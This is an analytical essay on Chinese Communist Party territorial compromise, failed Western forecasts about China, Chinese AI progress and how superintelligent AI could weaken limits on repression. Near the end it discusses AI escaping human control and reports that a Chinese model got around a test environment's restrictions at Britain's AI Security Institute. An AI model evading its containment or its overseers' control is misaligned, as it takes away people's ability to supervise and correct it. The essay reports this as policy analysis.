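Taylor Fravel's *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) examined all 23 territorial disputes that China had between 1949 and 2005. China offered to compromise in 17 of them, and usually accepted less than half of the disputed land. Its willingness depended heavily on the kind of territory:

| Territory | Disputes | China offered a compromise |
|---|---|---|
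| Land borders | 16 | 16 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 |
| Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan | 3 | 0 |

Fravel argues that trouble at home made the leaders more cooperative abroad. A government usually loses little by leaving a territorial claim unsettled for decades. But if a rebellion breaks out near the border, the government needs the neighbour not to shelter the rebels. Leaders who badly need that help may give up land to get it.

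The 1959 revolt in Tibet is a clear example. China had recently put off Nepal's request for border talks and let negotiations with Burma stall. In January 1960, while the army was still crushing the revolt, the Party's top leaders agreed to settle the borders with India, Burma and Nepal through compromise. China got 18% of the land it disputed with Burma and 6% of the land it disputed with Nepal. Nepal also let Chinese troops carry out limited operations against Tibetan rebels on its territory.

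The same thing happened in Central Asia in the 1990s. The Soviet collapse left three weak new states on China's border, which gave China an ideal chance to press its old claims. But there were bombings and armed clashes in Xinjiang, and Beijing wanted its neighbours to stop helping separatists. It settled for about 22% of the land it disputed with Kazakhstan and 32% with Kyrgyzstan. In the Pamir mountains of Tajikistan, it kept about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed. Kazakhstan, for its part, sent suspected separatists back to China and closed newspapers.

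In these cases China combined harsh repression at home with moderation abroad, which counts against inferring aggression from repression. The cases also support the insecurity reading. But Fravel points out that such peaceful behaviour does not necessarily have a benign source, and some of what China got in return was help with the repression.

Other explanations fit less well. China first offered territorial compromises to Burma, Nepal and India while its relations with Moscow were still cordial, so the offers are hard to explain as an attempt to win allies against the Soviet Union. Fravel's account has exceptions too. China compromised three times without any serious threat at home, most recently with Russia in 2004, and it offered nothing new during the chaos of the early Cultural Revolution. Fravel replies that Mao's leadership created that chaos deliberately and that the foreign ministry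 had largely stopped working. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove.

Insecurity did not always prevent war, either. In 1962 China was recovering from a famine that had killed 20 to 30 million people, and tens of thousands of Kazakhs had fled from Xinjiang to the Soviet Union. India was setting up military posts on disputed land, which Chinese leaders saw as a challenge to their hold on Tibet. China repeatedly asked for talks, and when India would not hold them without conditions, China attacked to force it to negotiate. In the same months China was making large concessions to Mongolia, North Korea and Pakistan.

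### The South China Sea and the Indian border since 2012

Fravel expected this cooperation to become less common. In the 2005 study, he predicted that China would have less reason to compromise with India and Bhutan as its control of Tibet and Xinjiang grew. He also thought a deal was unlikely over the offshore islands, which China can claim with little effort and which have almost no effect on the Party's security at home.

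Events at sea have largely followed that forecast. In 2012 China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef that the Philippines also claims, after a standoff between the two countries' ships. In late 2013 it began building artificial islands in the Spratlys, which several countries claim. Xi said in Washington in September 2015 that China did not intend to militarise them, an assurance that required him to give up almost nothing, and by 2018 China had put missiles on some of them. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of the legal basis for China's maritime claims, and Beijing refused to accept the ruling. Fravel (2015) writes in *Things Fall Apart* that China's successful diplomacy with its neighbours had begun to unravel as it asserted its maritime claims.

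The count of 23 disputes also makes China look more accommodating than it has been at sea. Fravel's definition of territorial disputes, given in a companion article, excludes conflicts over exclusive economic zones, the waters where a coastal state controls fishing and drilling. Much of the friction in the South China Sea is about these waters.

Chinese and Indian troops faced each other for more than two months in 2017 at Doklam, which both China and Bhutan claim. In June 2020, a fight in the Galwan valley killed 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers, the first deaths on the border in 45 years. The two countries agreed on new patrol arrangements in October 2024 but did not settle who owns the land.

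The Galwan fight is a problem for any simple version of Fravel's theory. China's leaders were dealing with the pandemic and were about to impose the national security law on Hong Kong, so they should have felt insecure and, according to the theory, been more willing to compromise. But Tibet and Xinjiang were quiet under very heavy policing, and India could offer no help with Hong Kong. The fight is consistent with a narrower version of the theory, in which the Party compromises when a neighbour can give it something it urgently needs.

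Someone might start with a 20% probability that the Party wants to control other countries. If the chance of such generous land settlements was 0.3 for a party that wanted control and 0.5 for one that didn't, that probability falls to about 13%. If the chances of China's later conduct at sea and on the Indian border were 0.9 and 0.6 respectively, it then rises to about 18%. These numbers are guesses, and China's growing navy could explain much of the change in its conduct, even if its leaders want the same things as before.

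If the narrower theory is right, a Party that could use superintelligent AI to find every separatist without help would not need Kazakhstan to send them back, and would lose one of its main reasons for giving up land. Fravel also cites research by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, who found that politically insecure leaders are less likely than secure ones to start an international crisis. A more secure Party might therefore be gentler with its own citizens but could also be harder for its neighbours to deal with.

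## How Western forecasts about China have fared

Any claim about how a more secure Party would behave is a forecast. Western scholars, politicians and journalists have made confident forecasts about China for decades. Several named a date or a clear outcome, so those can be checked against what happened.

### Rich but not free

Henry Rowen, an economist at Stanford, made the most precise forecasts. He noticed that nearly all rich countries are free, except those that get their wealth from oil and other raw materials. In 1996 he predicted that economic growth would make China at least Partly Free by 2015 on Freedom House's scale of Not Free, Partly Free and Free.

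Rowen (2001), in *The Growth of Freedoms in China*, redid the calculation and moved the date to 2020. He counted 31 countries with incomes above $7,500 per person in 1998, and all were at least Partly Free. He expected China to reach that income by 2020 if its income per person grew by 4.5% a year. Rowen (2007), in *When will the Chinese people be free?*, returned to 2015 as the date for Partly Free and predicted that China would be Free by 2025.

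China's economy grew much faster than Rowen had assumed, but political freedom did not follow. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), which covers events in 2025, rates China Not Free, with 9 points out of 100. Its score for political rights is minus 2 out of 40, because it earns one point for its efforts against corruption and loses three for deliberately changing the ethnic make-up of minority regions. Freedom House's ratings are a fair test of Rowen's forecasts because he chose them as his measure.

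Rowen admitted that no strong theory explained the link between income and freedom, and relied on the correlation and on examples close to China. In an article carried by the Hoover Institution, he noted that South Korea's freedom score had risen from 33 out of 100 in 1974 to 84 in 1995. But South Korea depended on the United States for its defence, and its rulers had no organisation like the Chinese Communist Party. Rowen also cited research by Adam Przeworski and colleagues, who found that democracies almost never collapse above a certain income. That finding doesn't imply that dictatorships become democracies at that income.

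Part of the error came from how Rowen applied his own method. *The Longest March* (2018) replicated his model and found that it did not predict democracy in China before 2030–35. Other scholars had been more cautious. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Democratic China?*, from the late 1990s, reports that the political scientist Robert Scalapino and many others considered democracy there "a distant prospect".

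### Clinton's bet on trade and the internet

In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (2000), Bill Clinton asked Congress to give China permanent normal trading status as it prepared to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). He argued that foreign competition would shrink the state companies that had provided people's jobs, homes, schools and clinics, leaving the government with fewer ways to control people. He expected the internet to weaken that control further. The number of internet addresses in China had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and he joked that controlling the internet would be like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall".

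Clinton was right about the economic changes. Most Chinese people no longer work for the state or rent their homes from it, and more than a billion of them are online. But the Party found other means of control. It made internet companies responsible for censoring their users, and it built the camera networks and neighbourhood grids that now cover China's cities.

Some people who knew the Party well shared Clinton's hopes for the WTO agreement. He quoted Martin Lee, the leader of Hong Kong's Democratic Party, who called the agreement the best long-term hope for China, and Ren Wanding, a dissident whom the Party had jailed twice. Twenty-one years later, a Hong Kong court gave Lee a suspended prison sentence over an unauthorised protest.

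Some early observers saw what the Party could do with the internet. In 2001 the researcher Greg Walton warned that Chinese police wanted to connect a vast database to cameras, face and speech recognition, smart cards and credit records. The same year, Shanthi Kalathil and Taylor Boas of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace studied China and Cuba and argued that authoritarian governments could limit the internet's political effects and use it for their own purposes. Unlike Clinton, who reasoned from how the internet had changed America, all three started with what the Chinese government was already doing.

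### What engagement was supposed to achieve

In *The China Reckoning*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2018, Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner argued that hopes like Clinton's had misled American policy for decades. Both had worked on Asia policy under Barack Obama. They wrote that Washington had repeatedly overestimated its power to shape China, and that trade and diplomacy had not made the country more open politically or economically. They also wrote that American military power had not stopped Beijing from challenging the United States in Asia.

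Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in The Washington Quarterly in 2019 that critics of engagement had misstated its aims. In his account, American officials mainly wanted China to take part in international institutions, and democracy was at most a distant hope. By that standard, engagement had some success. For example, China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996.

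Clinton was sometimes cautious and sometimes confident about whether trade would change China politically. He said WTO membership would not create a free society overnight and did not guarantee political reform. A week earlier, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he had said nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years. A speech supporting the trade bill, published by the White House (2000) in May, also left open whether China would end up as a dictatorship or a democracy. But in the speech where he made the Jell-O joke, Clinton said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand".

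Johnston seems right that democracy was not the official test of the engagement policy, and Campbell and Ratner seem right that many people expected China to become freer. A president who needs votes in Congress also has reason to promise more than he believes. Confident forecasts that China would become freer were wrong. It is harder to say whether engagement failed, because nobody knows how China would have developed if the United States had shut it out.

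### The collapse that didn't come

In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), Gordon Chang, an American lawyer who had worked in Shanghai, argued that joining the WTO would destroy the Communist Party. He wrote that state companies were failing, the big banks were insolvent, and tens of millions of people had no work. He expected foreign competition to make these problems worse, and some small incident to set off an uprising that the government could not contain. He thought Beijing had about five years to fix the problems. Outside the Beltway's *China's Coming Collapse?* quotes his outer limit as "five years, perhaps ten".

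Many of the problems Chang described were real. In the updated edition, he wrote about protests in March 2002 by tens of thousands of workers in the north-eastern cities of Daqing and Liaoyang. But he treated the government as unable to respond. The government took bad loans off the banks' books and gave the banks new capital. Growth, which he had expected to keep slowing, rose above 10% a year from 2003 to 2007. In December 2011, Chang admitted he had been wrong, but said he was only a year off and that the Party would fall in 2012.

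The Taiwanese sociologist Wu (2002) gave a better account at the time, which he summarized as "no alternative, no collapse". He argued that a dictatorship could look vulnerable and still survive, because people with no alternative to it would look after their own interests and tolerate some instability.

David Shambaugh, whose earlier book had stressed the Party's ability to adapt as well as its decay, made a more careful forecast of decline. In *The Coming Chinese Crackup* (2015), he wrote that "the endgame of Chinese communist rule has now begun". He pointed to rich people moving abroad, officials who repeated slogans without believing them, corruption, a stalled economy and a severe crackdown. In The New York Times' *Q. and A.: David Shambaugh on the Risks to Chinese Communist Rule* (2015), he said he expected a long decline and that his views were more nuanced than the newspaper headline.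 He gave no date for the end, which made the forecast almost impossible to refute. But in a book published the next year, nearly a decade ago, he suggested that the Party would probably crumble within a decade or so unless it made major political reforms.

Shambaugh rightly rejected some experts' view that Xi was tightening control only to prepare for reform later. He also thought the crackdown showed that the leaders were anxious, which is the insecurity reading. But he mistakenly inferred that the system was fragile. Leaders can be frightened without being in much danger, particularly if fear makes them act early, so the insecurity reading gives no reason to expect the Party to fall soon.

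### Censorship and Chinese language models

Shambaugh also wrote that China would never become an innovative society unless it relaxed its political controls. After ChatGPT appeared, several writers applied the same idea to AI. Foreign Policy's *China's Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say* (2023) warned that censorship might "dramatically hinder" Chinese language models. *Stephen Roach thinks China is poorly positioned to capitalise on recent advances* argued that China would have "small language models" because deleting so much history and politics left developers with less text to train them on.

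The most detailed version was *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (June 2023), by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding. They wrote that China was "years, not months" behind, and Chinese researchers had told them that the gap was at least two or three years. One Chinese chief executive joked that the country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine might refer to 1989. Toner, Xiao and Ding thought that new rules, including a draft that would have made companies verify the truth of their training data, could be a real obstacle. They acknowledged that Chinese AI might still improve. They wrote mainly to show that the United States could regulate AI without handing the lead to China.

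China caught up much faster than this suggested. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight (downloadable) model and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed closed models by 177 days. DeepSeek's R1 had trailed by only 130 days when it came out in January 2025, less than two years after the forecasts.

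Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. None of these estimates supports a gap of several years between the best public models, though the leading American companies also have stronger models they have not released.

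The forecasters gave too much weight to political text, because much of a model's value comes from code, mathematics and science, which censors mostly leave alone. They also treated the draft rules as more fixed than they were. The final version, published that July, softened the demand for accurate training data, and the 2025 standard put a limit on needless refusals.

Censorship may still have slowed China's AI development, since nobody can observe what its companies would have built without it. Anthropic attributes how close they are to American companies to their talent, loopholes in the chip controls, and distillation. It attributes the remaining gap to a shortage of chips, which Toner and colleagues had also identified as a problem. So censorship has probably held China back somewhat, but much less than the forecasters expected, and the Party has not had to choose between censorship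 and capable AI.

Forecasters have also overestimated China. Roach recalls that Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor and computer scientist, argued in 2018 that China's strength in applying AI would soon outweigh America's strength in discovery. Lee did not foresee how much language models would matter, and American companies still lead. Anthropic's forecast for 2028 can't be scored yet.

### How often confident experts are wrong

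*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the American psychologist Philip Tetlock, gives better evidence of how reliable experts are in general than a handful of famous mistakes does. Over nearly two decades, Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events, and gathered about 82,000 forecasts. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as more political freedom in a country, less, or no change.

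On average, the experts did slightly worse than if they had given each of the three outcomes the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Events the experts considered impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of those they considered certain or nearly certain didn't happen. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, especially in long-range forecasts about their own subject. Better-known experts also tended to be less accurate. In a later book with Dan Gardner, Tetlock wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance as their forecasts reached about five years ahead.

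Tetlock scored forecasts partly by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Chang gave no probability, but suppose he had put a 90% chance on the Party falling by the end of 2011. His score would be 0.9², or 0.81. In Frantz and colleagues' study, the average dictatorship had a 3.7% risk of collapse each year, or about 31% over ten years. Someone who knew only that China was a dictatorship could have used the ten-year figure and scored about 0.10.

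Chang's claim that he was off by only a year also fits a pattern in Tetlock's study, in which experts whose predictions failed often said they had been wrong only about the timing. That excuse is sometimes valid, but if forecasters can always move the date, they never have to give up the theory when a prediction fails.

Most forecasters who were wrong about China assumed that one cause would be decisive and that the Party would not adjust to it. Rowen focused on income, Clinton on trade and the internet, Chang on economic weakness, and the AI sceptics on censorship. Some people overestimated the Party's control in much the same way, for example by believing that China had a universal social credit score. Extending a trend also misled people, although Tetlock found that it usually beats expert judgment. Rowen correctly predicted that income would keep growing, but he assumed that freedom would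 rise with it.

In *The China Fantasy* (2007), the American journalist James Mann complained that Americans discussed only two futures for China, gradual liberalisation and violent upheaval. He asked them to consider a third, that it might become rich and powerful while remaining a repressive one-party state. China has followed that third course in the nearly 20 years since.

Even a successful forecast can rest on poor reasons. In *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003), Andrew Nathan argued that the Party had become stronger partly because it now had settled rules for replacing its leaders. The Party survived, as he expected, but Xi broke those rules by taking a third term.

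### Claims of permanence and claims of softening

The argument that a secure Party would repress less resembles Rowen's and Clinton's forecasts. Each predicts that a single change, whether wealth, trade or safety from overthrow, would make the Party relax. Rowen had a strong correlation across dozens of countries, but no comparable correlation exists for regimes that nobody can overthrow. The failed forecasts don't directly test the argument, because they concerned a Party that could fall, but they are a reason to doubt any confident prediction that a secure Party would relax.

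Confident claims that the Party's rule is permanent go further than the track record supports. Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, writes that power in China is "nearly impossible ever to lose". Forecasts that the Party would survive have been right every time since 1949, but they covered only years or decades. Experts who expected communist rule in Eastern Europe to continue were also right for 40 years, until it collapsed in 1989.

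Predicting that a regime will be permanent is also a much stronger claim than predicting that it will survive. For a regime to have a 95% chance of lasting 100 years, its risk of falling each year must average no more than about 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which is roughly one-seventieth of the average Frantz and colleagues found. Superintelligent AI might make rulers that safe, but a forecaster who is nearly certain of it is assuming that one cause will overcome everything that has brought down governments in the past, including quarrels among the rulers.

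Past forecasting errors are a better reason to avoid extreme probabilities than to favour either side. If someone is 95% sure that a Party with superintelligent AI would rule permanently, Tetlock's results suggest a figure closer to 75%. Someone who thinks it almost impossible should perhaps say 15%. Both numbers are rough, because none of Tetlock's questions involved anything like superintelligent AI. But even 15% is above the 10% chance that might be enough for the race proponents' case.

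The record also partly supports race proponents' view of the nearer future. Forecasters who expected new technology to weaken the Party's control have mostly been wrong, and those who expected the Party to put it to use have mostly been right. AI now seems a much more promising tool for a dictatorship than the internet did in 2000.

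## Which limits on repression superintelligent AI would remove

How much AI would help the Party repress people depends on what limits that repression now. The Party needs people to carry out its orders, it can't reliably tell who will cause trouble, and its local officials have interests of their own. It also has to consider how its citizens and other countries will react. Superintelligent AI would weaken some of these limits more than others, and it could add a new one because it might not obey the Party.

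### The people who carry out orders

Amodei argues that today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they depend on humans, who "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He thinks AI-enabled autocracies would have no such limits. Anthropic's *2028* also stresses that today's autocracies depend on people.

Enforcers have refused orders at a few decisive moments. In December 1989 the Romanian army, which had been shooting protesters for days, changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell. In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials detained Gorbachev and prepared to storm the Russian parliament, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to do it, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Xi was worried about this kind of failure when he told officials that the Soviet party had lost control of the army.

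More often, a refusal has changed little. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters. The army went in under other officers, and a military court sentenced Xu to five years in prison. In Novocherkassk in 1962, General Matvei Shaposhnikov refused to send tanks against strikers, but other troops shot them. Wang Yongzhi, a county official in Xinjiang, quietly released more than 7,000 people from the camps, according to internal documents that The New York Times published in 2019. The Party removed and prosecuted Wang, and mass detention continued.

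Many people obey even when refusing is safe. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion ordered in July 1942 to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Its commander told the older men that they could step out if they did not feel up to it. About a dozen of the nearly 500 men stepped out at first, and the battalion killed about 1,500 people. Ordinary people's moral limits seem weaker than Amodei's argument requires.

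Dependence on enforcers therefore probably limits how long regimes last more than how cruel they are. If ten commanders each had an independent 10% chance of refusing an order, there would be only about a 1 in 7,000 chance that six or more would refuse. Mass defections can happen because officers watch one another and are more willing to refuse once others have. AI could prevent such defections long before robots replaced soldiers, by reading officers' messages and telling leaders who was wavering.

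Replacing the soldiers would be harder. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, enough to follow every citizen. Bauschard points out that drones require minerals, factories, energy and engineers, so a government that relied on them would still need a lot of people until AI could run the factories too. But a factory worker is much further from the violence than a soldier facing a crowd, and has less opportunity to stop it. If a few dozen loyal operators could control the drones, the leaders would face little risk of an army changing sides and would have less need to share power with their security agencies.

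### Finding 100 organisers among a million people

Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that prediction errors also limit repression. Any system that rates people by risk needs a threshold above which the police act. A lower threshold misses fewer real opponents but catches more innocent people, which can provoke a backlash. They call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and think better engineering cannot remove it, because real threats are rare, people adapt to surveillance, and officials manipulate the figures.

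The rarity of threats matters a great deal. Imagine a million people, 100 of whom are organising against the government, and a detector that catches 99% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It finds 99 organisers, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Lowering the rate of false alarms changes the list dramatically:

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Organisers caught | False alarms | Share of the list who are organisers |
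|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | about 10 | 91% |

At an error rate of 0.001%, someone would still have to set a threshold, so the dilemma would formally remain. But it would hardly matter to a government that missed one organiser and wrongly flagged ten people in a million.

AI could also reduce false alarms by making it practical to check every suspect twice. If investigators rechecked everyone on the first list using a method with the same error rates, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the first method's, about 98 organisers and 100 innocent people would remain. Such checks exhausted the police in Xinjiang, but AI agents could investigate every name. In practice a second check would help less than this because the methods' mistakes would overlap. For example, an innocent person with suspicious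 friends may look guilty to any method.

Even superintelligent AI probably could not predict organising with a false alarm rate as low as 0.001%. Many people who protested in November 2022 probably had no plan to do so before the fire in Urumqi, so a week earlier there was no intention to detect. A government that detains people before they act also never learns which of them would have acted, so it is hard for it to measure or correct its mistakes. It could leave some suspects alone to find out, but that would be risky if they were real organisers.

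Opinions should be easier to detect, because people already hold them. Amodei thinks powerful AI might identify even critics who have never spoken out. But if 20% of the million people disagreed with the government about something important, an accurate list would have 200,000 names. The government would then have to decide how many of them it could realistically punish.

False alarms also limit repression only if the people wrongly flagged can cause trouble. In Xinjiang, the Party detained far more people than could plausibly have been terrorists, and it did not back down. The zero-COVID reversal, which Anastasopoulos and Lian cite as a case of backlash, only loosely fits their argument, because the lockdowns deliberately confined whole cities rather than people predicted to be dangerous.

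If the Party could detect threats much more accurately, its response would help outsiders judge whether it represses out of fear or out of a desire for unlimited control. A fearful party could use the improved detection to leave more people alone, while one that wanted unlimited control would be more likely to widen its definition of a threat to keep its list of targets long.

### Local officials

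Beijing judges local officials partly on whether they keep their areas quiet. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that this gives officials a strong reason to block petitions and protests and to manipulate the figures they report. City officials in Henan turned depositors' health codes red to stop a protest, and some disease-control officials hid COVID cases.

Beijing has tried to supervise the algorithms themselves. Since March 2022, major platforms whose recommendations could affect public opinion have had to file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator and update them when the algorithms change. The two scholars see this as evidence of a struggle over how much error the state can tolerate. The rule could equally show that the state wants to control what the platforms promote.

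Superintelligent AI would probably greatly reduce local officials' discretion. Leaders in Beijing could check a county's reports against its phone records, hospital admissions and camera footage, and would depend less on the informants whom Pei considers important. Local departments might refuse to share their data, as many did with the social credit system. But Amodei thinks sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, in which case Beijing would not need their cooperation.

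Central control by AI might help people in China in some ways and hurt them in others. Some local officials are harsher than Beijing wants, while others protect people by delaying or by not looking very hard, and AI could curb both. It would also deprive Beijing of the excuse that local officials were at fault. After the Henan scandal, inspectors could blame a few city officials, but if a central system had turned the health codes red, people would have had more reason to blame the Party's leaders.

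### Protest at home

Protesters can threaten to bring a government down or help push it to drop a policy, as they did with zero-COVID. If police had AI that read messages as people wrote them, they could stop most planned protests before anyone reached the street. Spontaneous protests would be harder to prevent, but police could disperse the crowd with drones instead of officers who might sympathise with it.

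AI could also remove much of people's power to pressure a government by refusing to work. A general strike hurts leaders because it stops the economy, and they usually need taxes from people who work. If AI and robots did most of the work, millions of people could strike with little effect on the economy or the government's revenue.

Amodei also expects propaganda to become much more effective. He suggests that a personal AI that had learned about someone over years could keep them loyal under repression that would make most populations rebel. He cites people who already form intense attachments to chatbots or develop delusions while using them. These cases show that AI can strongly affect some people, but not that a government could use it to direct most people's opinions. Surveillance, drones and a workforce of machines could weaken protest even without more effective propaganda.

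### Resistance from other countries

Foreign governments have done little to restrain the Party's repression inside China, so removing their influence might not change much there. They do more to limit what China can do abroad. How much AI weakened that limit would depend on how much better China's AI was than everyone else's.

Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter an AI-equipped China from conquering other countries. He worries that powerful AI could locate missile submarines, manipulate the people who run nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. It might also let one country take control of another through surveillance and propaganda, without any obvious moment at which to retaliate. He admits that all of this may be impossible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. He also thinks other defences, such as drones that fight drones, would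 need comparably powerful AI.

Bauschard argues that an AI lead matters only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as crippling the other's infrastructure with cyberattacks it can't detect or recover from. He cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although sources define a data centre differently. China therefore looks unlikely to gain a lead large enough to overcome all foreign resistance any time soon. Amodei would reply that each generation of AI helps build the next, so a small lead could grow quickly.

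### Whether the AI would obey

The argument so far assumes that the AI would obey the Party. Bauschard objects that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but treats the same AI as an obedient tool of the state when he discusses China. The objection is a little unfair to Amodei, but it is stronger against forecasts of permanent entrenchment, which require the AI to keep obeying for decades. If the Party replaced its officers with AI, it would have to fear a mutiny by the AI instead.

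That would not necessarily help anyone else. AI that stopped obeying the Party might be no kinder to the people the Party had ruled.

Chinese regulators have been planning for a loss of control over AI since at least 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Their safety framework that year said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 the regulator issued guidelines telling developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and saying that users should keep the final decision. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

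Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told People's Daily (2026) that training AI on human feedback, a common way to make models behave as people want, would probably not work on superintelligence. Zeng recommended slowing down a little to get the safety right, and China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts in English. Zeng also thinks AI that developed its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism would be safer than AI that followed values imposed from outside. But AI with real empathy might refuse to help jail a student over a petition, so a government that wants AI for repression has a reason to avoid the kind Zeng considers safest.

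In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, as jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). (Some Chinese readers take the term more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence.) Chen Yixin's September essay had left this danger out. Matt Sheehan, an American researcher who studies Chinese AI policy, called the *Qiushi* warning the strongest language on existential risk yet in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the warning may be only the journal's own view, and it did not include a call to slow down.

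If the Party's leaders share this fear, they may hesitate to give AI control of the police and the army, since they could lose power by doing so. They might take the risk anyway if they thought the United States was about to gain a decisive lead.

### The Trump–Xi guardrails

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss some of these dangers. Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day, according to jacquesthibs, Trump announced that they had agreed to create "joint guardrails" for AI.

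The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the only real detail. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. The two governments also still disagree on wider rules, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

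Even a binding agreement on these terms would do little to limit repression. Bessent described a rule for major military operations, which would not obviously cover police work inside China. One person's approval could also be enough to satisfy the rule. The Romanian army could bring down Ceaușescu because he needed thousands of soldiers to obey him, and this rule would not make a leader depend on that many people. Amodei similarly fears that in democracies, too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

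### Later leaders and other governments

Xi is 73, and a successor would inherit any AI that the Party builds. Even someone who knew exactly what Xi wants could predict little about how the Party would use it in 30 years. Leaders who built a system of control out of fear, and used it sparingly, could leave it to someone who enjoyed using it. If the system needed only a few operators, a small faction could seize it from the rest of the Party.

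Any other state with such AI would raise the same questions. Amodei worries about democracies too, because AI tools need so few people to run them that a government could get around the safeguards against using its army and spies on its own citizens. He thinks, for example, that the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and that AI could infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings.

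Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who distrusts Anthropic, wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, according to Zhang. That would stop one company from keeping it to itself, but a government with more chips could still run far more copies than its citizens. Unlike the Party, democratic governments face courts and elections. But a court can restrain a president only if officials and soldiers carry out its rulings, and if AI did their work, the president would need fewer of them to agree.
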